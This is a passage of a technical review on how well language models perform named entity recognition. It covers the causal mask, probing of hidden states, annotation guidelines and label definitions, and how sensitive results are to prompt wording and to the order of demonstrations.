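A decoder has trouble giving an entity's character positions because it reads tokens, which vary in length, and learns only indirectly how many characters each one contains. Correct positions would remove the need to copy names and would show which occurrence of a repeated name is meant. When Semin and colleagues asked for the start and end of each entity as character positions, Llama-3.3-70B's F1 on NER was 27.7. It rose to 70.0 when they printed the position before every word of the input, still below the 81.7 for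 copying the names. In another task, Google's Gemma-4-31B marked a stretch of Czech that began inside the word "letadla" and ended inside "letět". A tagger doesn't need to count characters, because the tokenizer records where each token starts and ends.

### Left-to-right attention

Inside a language model, each token has a vector, its hidden state, which every layer updates with information from other tokens. The layer does this through attention: it gives token j a weight in the update of token i, and the weight is proportional to

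exp(sᵢⱼ + Mᵢⱼ),

where sᵢⱼ measures how relevant j is to i. In an encoder M is always zero. In a decoder M is zero for the token itself and everything before it, and minus infinity for everything after it, which makes those weights exactly zero. This rule, the causal mask, stops a decoder in training from simply looking up the next token it is supposed to predict.

The mask also prevents a name's hidden state from using any text to the right of the name. *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers* (Popovič and Färber, 2024) illustrates this with "Harry Potter is a book title". When the decoder reaches "Potter", it has seen only the name, and a classifier that reads its hidden state at that point labels the name a person. In "The book is titled Harry Potter", the same classifier correctly labels it a work of art.

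*Label Supervised LLaMA Finetuning* (2023) reported that tagging is much worse with the mask in place. Dukić and Šnajder (2024), in *Looking Right is Sometimes Right*, measured the mask's effect on two decoders with 7 billion parameters. They added a tagging layer to each and fine-tuned them on CoNLL-2003, with and without the mask. The table gives exact-match F1, and the last column shows the same decoders fine-tuned to write out the entities, with the mask on.

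| Model | Tagging, with mask | Tagging, without mask | Writing out the entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 74.4 | 90.8 | 77.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.6 | 92.7 | 88.7 |

Removing the mask added about 17 points to each model's tagging score, but this gain does not carry over directly to prompting. A decoder writes its answer after the text, so the answer's tokens can attend to all of the text, including "is a book title". Mistral-7B gained 13 of those 17 points by writing out the entities with the mask unchanged, which fits this explanation. Llama2-7B gained less than three points from writing, so position in the prompt can't be the only factor.

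The pre-training task seems to matter apart from the mask, since filling in blanks appears to prepare a small model for tagging better than predicting the next token does. Dukić and Šnajder also trained an encoder and a decoder from scratch on the same books, with 68 million parameters each. After about four passes through the books, the encoder was the better starting point for NER, and removing the decoder's mask did not help. At 7 billion parameters, however, both unmasked decoders beat RoBERTa-large, a much smaller encoder, which scored 90.0.

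### What a plain decoder can find

If next-token prediction were unsuited to NER, a decoder trained only to predict the next token should do very badly at the task. Epure and Hennequin (2021) tested this in *Probing Pre-trained Auto-regressive Language Models for Named Entity Typing and Recognition*, using a medium-sized version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor.

They first gave GPT-2 names without any context. To find the type of "Cinderella", they compared statements such as "Cinderella is a city" and "Cinderella is a character" and chose the one with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to the model, averaged over its tokens. On the names in CoNLL-2003, this method gave an F1 of 90 for people, 70 for organisations and 66 for locations.

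They then tested NER with 16 demonstrations, nine containing an entity of the target type and seven drawn at random from the other sentences. On CoNLL-2003, GPT-2 scored 74 for people, 79 for locations and 73 for organisations. On WNUT 2017, its scores ranged from 45 for products to 68 for people. These are good results for a small model with no instruction tuning, but the test was lenient. Each prompt called for one entity of one type, and any entity of that type in the sentence counted as correct, even with small differences in spelling. GPT-2 therefore never had to produce a complete list or stop at the right point.

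Chen and colleagues required complete answers, and their larger GPT-2 scored only 39.6 on the same news dataset with five demonstrations per type. We would expect this pattern if finding a name is easier than listing every name. But the two studies also used different prompts, test sentences and scoring rules, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Epure and Hennequin also replaced only the names in the WNUT 2017 test sentences. F1 for people rose from 68 to 81 with common names such as Mary and Steve, and fell to 63 with random strings such as "xgwqicng". They concluded that GPT-2 relied more on the name than on the words around it. With random strings, F1 was still between 44 and 65 for every entity type. Some of that must come from the context, though a string like "xgwqicng" is also easy to pick out because it looks odd.

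### Reading entities from the hidden states

Prompting tests only what a decoder outputs, so researchers test what its hidden states encode about the text by training a small classifier, or probe, on those states without changing the decoder's weights.

Popovič and Färber trained two probes on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). One predicts an entity type from each token's hidden state. The other uses attention weights to identify spans, but only after the model has processed one token past the end of a candidate span, because "New York" might be the start of "New York Film Festival". The whole span then gets the type predicted at its last token, since the decoder has processed the full name by that point.

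With these probes, GPT-2 XL reached an exact-match F1 of 85.1 on CoNLL-2003, compared with the 39.6 that Chen and colleagues got by prompting it. This could suggest that the model had an ability that prompting failed to draw out. But the probes had learned from the full training set, while the prompt contained only a few demonstrations. Popovič and Färber also tried a version that compares each new token with a few labelled examples:

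| Labelled examples | GPT-2 XL, prompted | GPT-2 XL, hidden states and attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| 100 | not tested | 57.7 |
| Full training set | not tested | 85.1 |

The evaluations were not identical, so only large differences are informative. Still, prompting did better than the probes with one example and equally well with five. Most of the gap between 39.6 and 85.1 therefore reflects the extra labelled data. The probes, with 11.5 million parameters, were also large enough to learn a good deal about NER themselves.

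Finding the spans was harder than assigning the types. The type probe was given the correct spans. On validation data, it scored 92.7 on OntoNotes, a large collection of labelled text, and the span probe scored 83.9. The scores were 98.9 and 75.5 on BC5CDR, and 61.1 and 39.8 on WNUT 2017. BC5CDR has only two types, which makes assigning them easy, but the type probe scored higher on every dataset.

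A much smaller probe provides better evidence that the decoder itself encodes the boundaries. The probe in *ToMMeR* (Morand, Tomeh and colleagues, 2025) has fewer than 300,000 parameters and was trained only on boundaries, not types. For each stretch of up to 25 tokens, it combines five numbers. Three measure how well the hidden states of the tokens in the stretch match its last token, and the other two are scores for the last token and the one after it. The probe's training labels were GPT-3.5's annotations of general text, so it was not trained to follow the annotation guidelines of the test datasets.

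The probe found 92.6% of the entities across thirteen NER datasets when attached to Llama-3.2-1B. Its precision against the official labels was only 23.2%, because it also marked many things that the datasets don't label. Morand and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini whether a sample of the marked spans were entities in a broad sense, corrected its answers using 1,800 human judgements, and estimated the true precision at about 90%. The definition was broad enough to include "philosopher" and "oxidation process", so high recall was easier to reach than in normal NER.

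The probe did worst on ACE 2005, where it found only 42% of the entities. That dataset counts pronouns as entities, and it includes "the" in "the president", where the probe marked only "president". The hidden states seem to contain good candidates for where a name or noun phrase begins and ends, but they can't contain the particular rule one group of annotators chose.

Morand and colleagues also trained a probe on each of the 16 layers. The probe on the first layer's output worked almost as well as the best one, so much of the signal probably comes from the words themselves and their close neighbours. Performance dropped noticeably at the last layer, which feeds the next-token prediction. They suggest that the model discards boundary information there to make room for that prediction. They did not test this explanation, but it would fit a decoder that encodes spans without a direct way to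 output them.

With an added entity-type classifier trained on each dataset, decoders and encoders performed about equally well. On CoNLL-2003, the best decoder tested scored 86.8 and RoBERTa-base scored 87.3. On NCBI-disease, the best decoder scored 82.1 and the better of two encoders scored 77.3. This suggests that next-token prediction does give a model usable information about entities, since otherwise the encoders should have scored clearly higher on both datasets.

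### Turning next-token data into tags

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo*, changed the training task and kept the text. They noticed that the next words of a passage often repeat something earlier in it, and that predicting such words amounts to extracting them. Take the passage "Ada Lovelace met Charles Babbage in 1833. The inventor of the machine was", with "Charles Babbage" as the next words. Next-token training raises the probability of "Charles" and then of "Babbage". The Cuckoo method turns the same passage into a tagging exercise:

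1. Find a span that already occurs earlier in the passage, here the second "Charles Babbage".
2. Cut the passage off just before the repetition.
3. In what remains, tag the first token of each earlier occurrence B and its other tokens I.
4. Tag everything else O.

A model trained this way marks the words that should come next instead of writing them. To extract people, a user ends the prompt with "The person is", and the model tags the answer in the text above.

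Peng and colleagues made 100 million exercises from web pages and 2.6 million from conversations used for instruction tuning. They also included spans that had not occurred before, with O as the correct tag for every token, so the model practised on null examples too. They used the exercises to train RoBERTa-large further, and called the result Cuckoo. For comparison, they trained OPT, a decoder of similar size, on the same sources by ordinary next-token prediction. They then fine-tuned each model on five examples per entity type:

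| Model | CoNLL-2003 | Average of four NER datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, no extra training | 33.8 | 46.8 |
| OPT, next-token prediction | 50.2 | 50.6 |
| Cuckoo, tagging | 73.6 | 66.3 |

Cuckoo beat OPT by almost 16 points on average, although the tagging exercises used only about 4% of the tokens in the text. Ordinary text evidently contains plenty of material for learning to extract, and a model learns more from it when the exercise has the same form as the final task. The experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from tagging, because Cuckoo is also an encoder and OPT is a decoder. Being an encoder was not enough on its own, since plain RoBERTa-large is also an encoder and did worse than OPT.

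These are fine-tuning results. With no labelled examples, Cuckoo averaged only 19.0. But it did show a limited form of in-context learning. When Peng and colleagues put five CoNLL-2003 examples in its input, its performance stayed steady or improved, while that of the other extraction models they tested fell sharply.

### Can training remove the mismatch?

Current decoders have been trained on far more than next-token prediction over ordinary text. Large collections of tagged NER data are public, and Semin and colleagues warn that models may have been trained on these formats during pre-training, which could favour some ways of asking for entities over others. Instruction tuning can also include extraction. An argument about plain pre-training therefore applies less and less to the models people prompt. Some of the specific weaknesses are also shrinking. Gemma-4-31B scored 94.7 on the artificial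 task with occurrence numbers, which requires counting identical strings.

The fine-tuned LLaMA decoder that beat every encoder in Zhan and colleagues' comparison was trained with the ordinary next-token loss and wrote its answer one token at a time. Writing out entities therefore does not prevent high accuracy. Fine-tuning can teach a decoder to copy names exactly, list them in a fixed order and stop only when none remain. A prompt has to produce the same behavior with an instruction and a few demonstrations.

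Even after fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues' models scored far lower when character positions had to be correct, so training on thousands of examples had not made them good at counting characters. The causal mask also limits the hidden states of the input tokens, but an answer written after the text can partly make up for this.

The mismatch therefore mainly limits what prompting can extract from a model. Decoders represent likely entity boundaries well enough for a tiny probe to find them, and with enough labelled examples they can write accurate answers. The probing evidence comes from small open models, but larger ones probably represent entities at least as well. Better prompting, such as asking for names instead of character positions, can recover some of the lost performance, but the model still can't apply an annotation rule that it hasn't learned and the prompt doesn't provide, such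 as whether to include "the" in "the president".

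## Why do models give the right span the wrong type?

The name of an entity type is often a poor guide to what belongs in it. *GoLLIE* (2023) points out that "person" excludes writers in the literature part of CrossNER and scientists in the science part. Relation types can be just as far from ordinary usage. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activist's hunger strike against the security forces. Under the rules for coding such events, announcing the strike counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it as yielding.

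A model learns the ordinary meanings of "person" and "location" in pre-training, and it can mislabel entities where the annotation guidelines depart from those meanings. This is probably why the fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B labeled "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location, despite the CoNLL-2003 rule that adjectives derived from names are miscellaneous. The Permian Basin is an oil and gas region in Texas, and the model seems to have associated the word with that place. Zhan and colleagues attribute the error to a conflict between such pre-trained knowledge and the dataset's rule.

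### How common are wrong types?

Zhan and colleagues categorized the errors on CoNLL-2003 for both this model and BERT-MRC, an encoder that treats NER as reading comprehension.

| Kind of error | LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | BERT-MRC |
|---|---|---|
| Right span, wrong type | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| Entity omitted | 13.7% | 45.5% |
| Entity marked where the reference has none | 25.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong boundary | 22.9% | 14.4% |

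These are shares of each model's own errors, so they don't show which model gives more entities the wrong type. The F1 scores, 93.85 for LLaMA and 93.04 for BERT-MRC, allow a rough estimate. Under exact match, a wrong type or boundary counts as two errors and any other error counts as one. On that basis, LLaMA made about 3.1 type errors for every 100 entities it got right, nearly the same as BERT-MRC's 3.0. Wrong types make up a larger share of LLaMA's errors mainly because it omitted far fewer entities, about 1.1 per 100 compared with 4.7.

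So the decoder's wider knowledge did not make it noticeably worse than an encoder at assigning types. But both models were trained on the full CoNLL-2003 training set, and we should expect a prompted model without that training to make more type errors than either.

### Replacing type names with letters

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuned models depend on the names of the types. They replaced organisation, person, location and miscellaneous with A, B, C and D in the data and fine-tuned eight models again. The instruction explained each letter in one version and only listed the letters in the other. Average F1 fell by 0.17 points with the explanations and rose by 0.01 without them. The models had learned what each letter covered from thousands of labelled sentences, so neither the names nor the definitions made a practical difference.

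They conclude that the models recognise entities and don't merely recall memorised entity-label pairs. The experiment supports the narrower claim that fine-tuned models can do without meaningful type names. Renaming the types doesn't stop a model from using what it knows about the entity itself. If type C covers Texas and Baghdad in the training data, a model that associates "Permian" with a region may well choose C.

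The result also can't be applied to prompting, where the model can learn what C means only from the prompt. He and colleagues ran a comparable test on four prompted models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model had to classify what one party in a news report had done to another as one of 15 types. When the prompt contained short definitions, the models averaged 61% accuracy with the real type names and an F1 of 57 with neutral names such as "LABEL_1". With demonstrations but no definitions, accuracy was 45% with the real names and F1 was only 15 with neutral ones.

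Accuracy and F1 aren't quite the same measure, and the neutral prompts still mentioned some of the original names, which may have confused the models. But the second drop is very large, and without definitions these models seem to have relied heavily on the type names. MetaNER's developers tried to prevent this by hiding most type names during training.

### Rules in place of examples

The obvious remedy is to put the annotation guidelines in the prompt, but they can be very long. Those for the ACE datasets run to more than 70 pages. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GuideNER*, had a language model work out short rules from the training data instead:

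1. The model reads a training sentence with its correct labels and writes a general rule for each entity. From a sentence about the Mohajir National Movement in Karachi, it derived the rules that a movement is an organisation and that a city is a location.
2. The model labels the same sentence again with the help of these rules, and a rule survives only if the model gets the corresponding entity right. In this example, the rule about cities survived and the rule about movements did not.
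3. A program counts how often each surviving rule occurs and keeps the most frequent ones for each type.

The final prompt contains these rules and a few examples to show the output format. The table gives F1 for text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, with 20 rules per type. GENIA is a molecular biology dataset, and GPT-NER is an earlier method that searches the training set for examples similar to each input.

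| Prompt | CoNLL-2003 | ACE 2005 | GENIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 72.4 | 51.3 | 46.3 |
| Retrieved examples (GPT-NER) | 85.9 | 60.0 | 52.1 |
| GuideNER without step 2 | 87.6 | 64.7 | 62.8 |
| GuideNER | 90.3 | 68.6 | 64.8 |

The comparison with ordinary examples favours GuideNER, because its rules summarise the whole training set while the examples are only a tiny part of it. GPT-NER is a fairer comparison, and GuideNER beat it on all three datasets with a much shorter prompt. But anyone with enough labelled data to derive the rules could also fine-tune a model, and LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 93.85 after fine-tuning on CoNLL-2003. GuideNER does need less data than the table suggests, since it scored 63.7 with only a fifth of the ACE 2005 training set.

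When Huang and colleagues retrieved only the five rules most similar to each sentence, F1 on CoNLL-2003 fell to 70.5, below the score with ordinary examples. A sentence about Karachi shares few words with a rule about cities, so a similarity search easily misses the rule.

Huang and colleagues also argue that examples are the wrong way to teach types, because models don't learn which label goes with which input. In their illustration, a prompt wrongly labels Amazon as a person, and the model still correctly labels Stephen Curry and LeBron James as people. But "person" is the usual label for those names, so the model did not need the examples to get them right. *PICLe* (2024) reports contrary evidence from entity detection, which means finding entities of a given kind. Replacing the correct answers in the demonstrations with entities from other sentences gave worse results than using no demonstrations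 at all. The models must therefore have used the link between input and answer, at least to decide which words to extract.

### Typical names for each type

*P-ICL* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) kept the demonstrations and added a few typical entities after each type name, such as London, China and California for locations. To choose these entities, it used BERT to turn every entity of a type in the training set into a vector, grouped the vectors into clusters with K-means, and took the entity nearest the centre of each cluster. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3-70B, averaged over five runs.

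| Prompt | CoNLL-2003 | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 demonstrations | 71.0 | 49.0 |
| 20 demonstrations | 73.6 | 51.0 |
| 10 demonstrations, 5 random names per type | 74.2 | 51.9 |
| 10 demonstrations, 5 typical names per type | 79.0 | 56.7 |

Five well-chosen names per type helped much more than ten extra demonstrations and take up far less space. Part of the benefit came from presenting the same information more clearly. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues used only names that already appeared in the demonstrations. With three demonstrations, this raised F1 on CoNLL-2003 from 65.2 to 71.2, even though the prompt contained no new labels.

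Typical names are of limited help with errors like "Permian", which happen at the edge of a category. London and China show that locations include cities and countries, but not how to label a place name used to describe something else.

### Full guidelines in biomedical prompts

Written guidelines cover such cases. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) put the original human guidelines for three biomedical datasets into the prompt, almost unedited. They tested three models on 100 abstracts per dataset and required an exact match of span and type. The table gives F1 before and after they added the guidelines to a short instruction that named the types. BioRED contains several types of biomedical entity.

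| Dataset | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-disease | 46 → 73 | 40 → 63 | 31 → 55 |
| BC5CDR | 80 → 85 | 68 → 76 | 58 → 64 |
| BioRED | 74 → 76 | 61 → 67 | 45 → 53 |

The gains on NCBI-disease were by far the largest, probably because of its entity types. Most experiments label every mention in this dataset simply as a disease, but Kim and colleagues used its four finer categories: specific diseases, classes of disease, disease names that modify another noun, and combined mentions such as "breast and ovarian cancer". A model can have extensive medical knowledge but no information about this scheme. The two types in BC5CDR, "chemical" and "disease", need much less explanation.

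Models also applied the guidelines better when they reasoned more. With the guidelines in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 69 on NCBI-disease at its low reasoning setting and 73 at its high one. DeepSeek's ordinary model scored 29, while the version that reasons step by step before answering scored 55.

Kim and colleagues then had each model improve the guidelines. The model labelled ten abstracts, compared its answers with the reference, and wrote a new rule for the most common kind of disagreement. This raised F1 on the test abstracts by only one to three points, but the individual changes help show how controllable the models are. GPT-5 had been missing classes of disease that appeared in lists of symptoms, so it wrote a rule to include them. On the ten abstracts, it then missed one such mention, down from seven.

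The new rule had its intended effect, but it also changed cases it was not meant for, in ways nobody could have predicted from its wording. Five specific diseases that GPT-5 had wrongly labelled as modifiers now got the right type, and some new false positives appeared.

Long lists of types may also cause errors. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhancing Scientific Named Entity Recognition via Large Language Models* that most sentences in three scientific datasets contain fewer than two of the available types, and they argue that the irrelevant types confuse the model. Their system uses a separate trained model to select the types likely to occur in each sentence. But it also relies on fine-tuning, so it does not solve the problem for prompting alone.

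### Definitions that contradict the label

Better scores with definitions don't prove that a model is following them, because a definition usually agrees with what the model would have done anyway. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposed a direct test that makes the two disagree by attaching each definition to the wrong label. If the definition of a protest is attached to the label "mobilise", a model that follows the prompt should answer "mobilise" when it reads about a protest.

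Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran this test on three collections of political texts. They used ten different reassignments and 1,000 texts per collection. These are the results for Mistral-7B with no demonstrations:

| Texts | Number of labels | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 11% | 56% | 33% |
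| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3% | 30% | 67% |

A model that picked labels at random would match the new definition about 13%, 8% and 2% of the time, so Mistral-7B did little better than chance. In a smaller test with one reassignment, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B followed the new definition for about a quarter of the texts in each of the first two collections and for none of the manifestos. Fine-tuning made two smaller models keep the original label more often on every collection. It reliably increased how often they followed the new definitions in only one of the six combinations of model and collection, by about two points.

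A study by He and colleagues got a similar result for relations between political actors. With swapped definitions, F1 against the new labels was between 6 and 19, depending on the prompting method. Their prompts still used some labels in the original sense, so part of this failure may come from contradictory instructions. But the same models had scored above 50 with definitions and neutral names, which suggests that they could use definitions when the type name didn't conflict with them.

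*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) found that models use definitions inconsistently and often fall back on what they have already learned, especially in general tasks. In one such task, GPT-4 had to label whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. When the definitions of these three labels were swapped, its agreement with the reference labels fell only from 0.83 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If GPT-4 had followed the swapped definitions, it would have disagreed with the reference most of the time. When the definitions were plainly wrong, it declined to answer, which users can at least notice easily.

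Larger models may be more responsive to the prompt. *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?* (2023) found that models gained the ability to follow altered definitions as they got larger, though unevenly across concepts. Studies disagree about whether small models can learn reversed labels from demonstrations. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that large models adopted the reversed labels and small ones mostly did not, and *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concluded that small models can't. However, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reported that even models with little more than a billion parameters learned them in some tasks.

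Changing the examples in the prompt along with the definitions makes a large difference. Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the training examples most similar to each text. F1 against the new labels was about 2 when every definition had a new label but the examples kept their old ones, and between 49 and 70 when the examples had the new labels too. The model may have learned the new labels from the examples rather than the definitions, since in tests with the original labels, a simple vote among the labels of the retrieved examples, with no language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that the examples brought on two of the collections. Editing a definition while leaving old examples in the prompt may therefore change very little.

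These tests all used classification, and none required a model to find spans. They are also harsher than most real guidelines, which adjust what a type includes but don't swap its meaning for another type's. The biomedical results show that a model can make good use of a definition that adds detail to a familiar idea. A definition that conflicts with the type's name is much less reliable, and changing the name is probably safer. For instance, a type for people that excludes writers could be named "person other than a writer" instead of "person".

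### Errors in the reference labels

Sometimes the reference is wrong and the model is right. In a sentence about playing "for New South Wales in the Super 12 next year", LLaMA labeled "Super 12" as miscellaneous, which Zhan and colleagues count as an error because the reference has no label there. But the Super 12 was a rugby competition, and their own prompt's definition of "miscellaneous" includes events. Even "Permian" is debatable. If it is short for the Permian Basin, it is a place name in front of a noun, like "London" in "London share prices", and the rule about adjectives does not clearly apply.

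Faulty reference labels matter most when scores are high. At an F1 of 93.85, LLaMA made roughly eight errors for every 100 entities it got right, so a few faulty labels per hundred would account for many of those errors. But faulty labels can't explain most of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning. When Zhan and colleagues repeated their tests on CleanCoNLL, a revision of CoNLL-2003 that corrects its annotation errors, all eight models prompted with five demonstrations still scored far below their fine-tuned versions.

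Inconsistent labels are a different problem from arbitrary ones. In the protest collection that Mishra and colleagues used, 40 of the training texts have conflicting labels for identical wording, and no set of rules could reproduce both answers. The CoNLL-2003 rule that "French" is miscellaneous is arbitrary, but people can apply it consistently, and a company whose database already follows it will need a model that does too. Someone starting a new project can instead make "nationality" a type of its own, so that the model can rely on the ordinary meaning of the name.

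## How much do results depend on the prompt and its examples?

Writing an extraction prompt involves choosing its wording and the selection, number and order of its demonstrations. Rewording the instruction or reordering the demonstrations doesn't change the task, so ideally it would hardly change the output. If it changes the output a lot, an F1 score measured with one prompt is a poor guide to the score with another. The most worrying results come from text classification, where the model picks one label for a whole text. There is less evidence from extraction, and it shows much smaller effects from rewording.

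### The order of the demonstrations

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 possible orders of four demonstrations with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes, which had to label film reviews as positive or negative. With the same model, accuracy was above 85% for some orders and close to chance for others. Good orders also didn't carry over between models. One order's accuracy fell from 88.7% with GPT-2 XL to 51.6% with the next smaller GPT-2. The rank correlation of the orders between a small GPT-3 and the full one was 0.05, so the best order for one was almost no help in predicting the best order for the other.

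Most of the bad prompts failed because the model gave nearly every text the same label. A larger model made results more consistent on film reviews, where the standard deviation across prompts was 10.8 points for GPT-2 XL and 0.6 for the full GPT-3. But size did not help on every task, and the full GPT-3 still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points when telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

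Newer models are steadier. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested fifteen of them on classification, multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems, though not on extraction. They wanted to know whether order matters as much as the choice of demonstrations, and measured both in the same experiment:

1. They drew ten different sets of demonstrations and sorted each set in a standard way, for instance by label and then alphabetically.
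2. They applied the same ten random shuffles to every sorted set. This gave 100 prompts, and they measured the accuracy aᵢⱼ of each one (set i in order j) on the same 500 test questions.
3. For order sensitivity, they took the standard deviation of accuracy over the ten orders of each set, and averaged the ten results.
4. For selection sensitivity, they took the standard deviation over the ten sets in each order, and again averaged the ten results.

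In symbols, with sd for standard deviation:

order sensitivity = [sd(a₁,₁, …, a₁,₁₀) + … + sd(a₁₀,₁, …, a₁₀,₁₀)] / 10

selection sensitivity = [sd(a₁,₁, …, a₁₀,₁) + … + sd(a₁,₁₀, …, a₁₀,₁₀)] / 10.

Averaged over all models and datasets, order sensitivity was 0.0197 and selection sensitivity was 0.0225, so shuffling the demonstrations mattered nearly as much as replacing all of them. But both figures are only about two percentage points of accuracy, far less than the swings in the 2021 experiments, and some of that is probably noise. If one of two equally good prompts is right and the other wrong on 10% of the 500 questions, chance alone will make their measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of about one point.

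The table gives both sensitivities in percentage points for some of the models.

| Model | Order | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.23 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| Gemma-2, 2 billion | 2.04 | 2.09 |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 1.84 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 2.77 | 3.93 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 1.57 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.34 | 1.98 |

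Li and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to vary less with order. This holds within most of the model families they tested, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama varied more than the 1-billion one. GPT-5 Nano, the only commercial model they tested, was slightly more sensitive to order than the smallest Qwen. A bigger or newer model may therefore still be sensitive to order.

A user can search for a good order of the examples. Li and colleagues scored up to 128 orders on a separate set of labelled questions and kept the best. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to get over 98% of the accuracy of the best order they found, and about 250 labelled questions were enough for the scoring. But the best order was specific to its dataset. An order that worked well for one collection of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another. Someone with 250 labelled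 sentences for an extraction task could instead put them all in the prompt.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the order of the demonstrations doesn't make a large difference for NER. Zhang and colleagues took a majority vote over three orders when labeling CrossNER, and this raised the average F1 of a BERT model trained on the labels from 83.0 to 83.7. If order had made a large difference, the three answers would have disagreed often and the vote would probably have helped more. But they applied the vote to only half of the sentences, and training BERT on thousands of labels may have reduced the effect of many of the errors even without it.

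### Wording and format

Ma and colleagues tested how the wording of instructions affects extraction. They wrote six versions of the instructions for the 2023 version of ChatGPT. One was empty, so the prompt contained only demonstrations and the new sentence. Others listed the types, defined each type, or told the model to act as an annotator and follow numbered steps. The demonstrations came from a pool of 20 labelled examples per type.

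| Task | Lowest F1 of the six versions | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| NER with 66 types | 56.8 | 58.3 |
| Relation extraction | 47.2 | 52.3 |
| Finding words that report an event | 41.6 | 44.0 |
| Finding who or what took part in an event | 49.2 | 51.5 |

On NER, the best and worst instructions scored 1.5 points apart, no more than the variation from drawing a different pool of examples. This is good evidence against the claim that in-context learning is too erratic for extraction. On relation extraction, the range was wider, and the most detailed instruction scored lowest.

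But the same result is less encouraging about controllability, because users can't steer the model with an instruction that makes no difference. NER F1 was 57.6 with an empty instruction, 58.3 with a plain one, and 57.7 when definitions of all 66 types were added to the plain one. ChatGPT seems to have learned the task almost entirely from the demonstrations. Wording probably matters more in a zero-shot prompt, which has no demonstrations, and newer models did make good use of full annotation guidelines in biomedical text.

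When Ma and colleagues rewrote the demonstrations and answers as computer code, F1 on NER fell from 57.6 to 53.2, a bigger difference than they found between any two instructions. They describe the two formats as comparable, which is fair for relation extraction (49.6 and 50.2) but not for NER.

Adding explanations of why each answer was correct to the demonstrations made results much worse. The researchers had a model write the explanations, then put them in the prompt for Codex, a relative of GPT-3 trained on code. F1 fell from 54.0 to 36.6 on NER and from 57.3 to 22.0 on relation extraction. The researchers suggest this happened because some explanations were poor, the added length left room for fewer demonstrations, and only sentences with something to extract had an explanation.

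Zhang and colleagues saw a similar but milder unexpected effect. When they asked models to "check and fix any errors" in annotations the models had produced, the models often deleted correct entities, apparently because the request implied that there were errors to find, and recall dropped noticeably.

A more extreme case of sensitivity to wording comes from a related task, in which a model labels the columns of a table, such as "Location" for a column containing London, Boston and Seattle. This resembles the part of NER that assigns types to entities, but the model doesn't have to find the spans. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (Meng, Cao and Pottinger, 2025) describes a system that labelled a column containing "on-schedule" as "Status Type" under one prompt and as "Date" under another with the same meaning.

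They also tested FLAN-T5 Base, a small instruction-tuned model, with three prompts on two collections of web tables. The scores here are F1 averaged over the types, with more weight on common types.

| Prompt | SOTAB (91 types) | VizNet (78 types) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal instruction | 30.1 | 19.3 |
| Clean paraphrase | 23.3 | 10.0 |
| Rambling, informal request | 17.6 | 0.4 |

The rambling prompt included remarks such as "It would be cool, I think", so its failure isn't very worrying. The clean paraphrase is a fairer test, and it nearly halved the score on VizNet. But the model was weak and had to choose from a long list of types, so its results are weak evidence of how a current large model would respond.

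Their remedy was to train the model on varied prompts. They turned each labelled column into several training prompts, using three templates that put the instruction, the values and the list of types in different orders. They also varied which values from the column went into the prompt. They then fine-tuned with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, A with r columns and B with r rows, and the model uses

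W + A × B.

With d = 4,096 and r = 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

After training on varied prompts, performance stayed stable on unseen prompts, and scores were higher than after training with a single template. Training on a third of the labelled columns with varied prompts gave about the same accuracy as training on all of them with one prompt. Updating every weight on a single template did not remove the sensitivity to the prompt, so the improvement must have come from the variety of prompts.

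This is fine-tuning, so someone who only writes prompts can't apply it. But instruction tuning also exposes a model to requests phrased in many ways, which may partly explain why rewording ChatGPT's instructions had so little effect on its results.

### What do demonstrations teach?

If demonstrations matter more than instructions, we might expect mistakes in them to hurt the results. *PICLe* tested this by deliberately corrupting the answers in the demonstrations. Mistral-7B extracted entities of one type at a time, such as chemicals or genes, from five biomedical datasets. Each prompt contained the ten training sentences most similar to the new one. The researchers deleted some correct entities, replaced some with entities from elsewhere in the dataset, or combined these changes with wrong additions. They varied the probability of each change from 10% to 90%.

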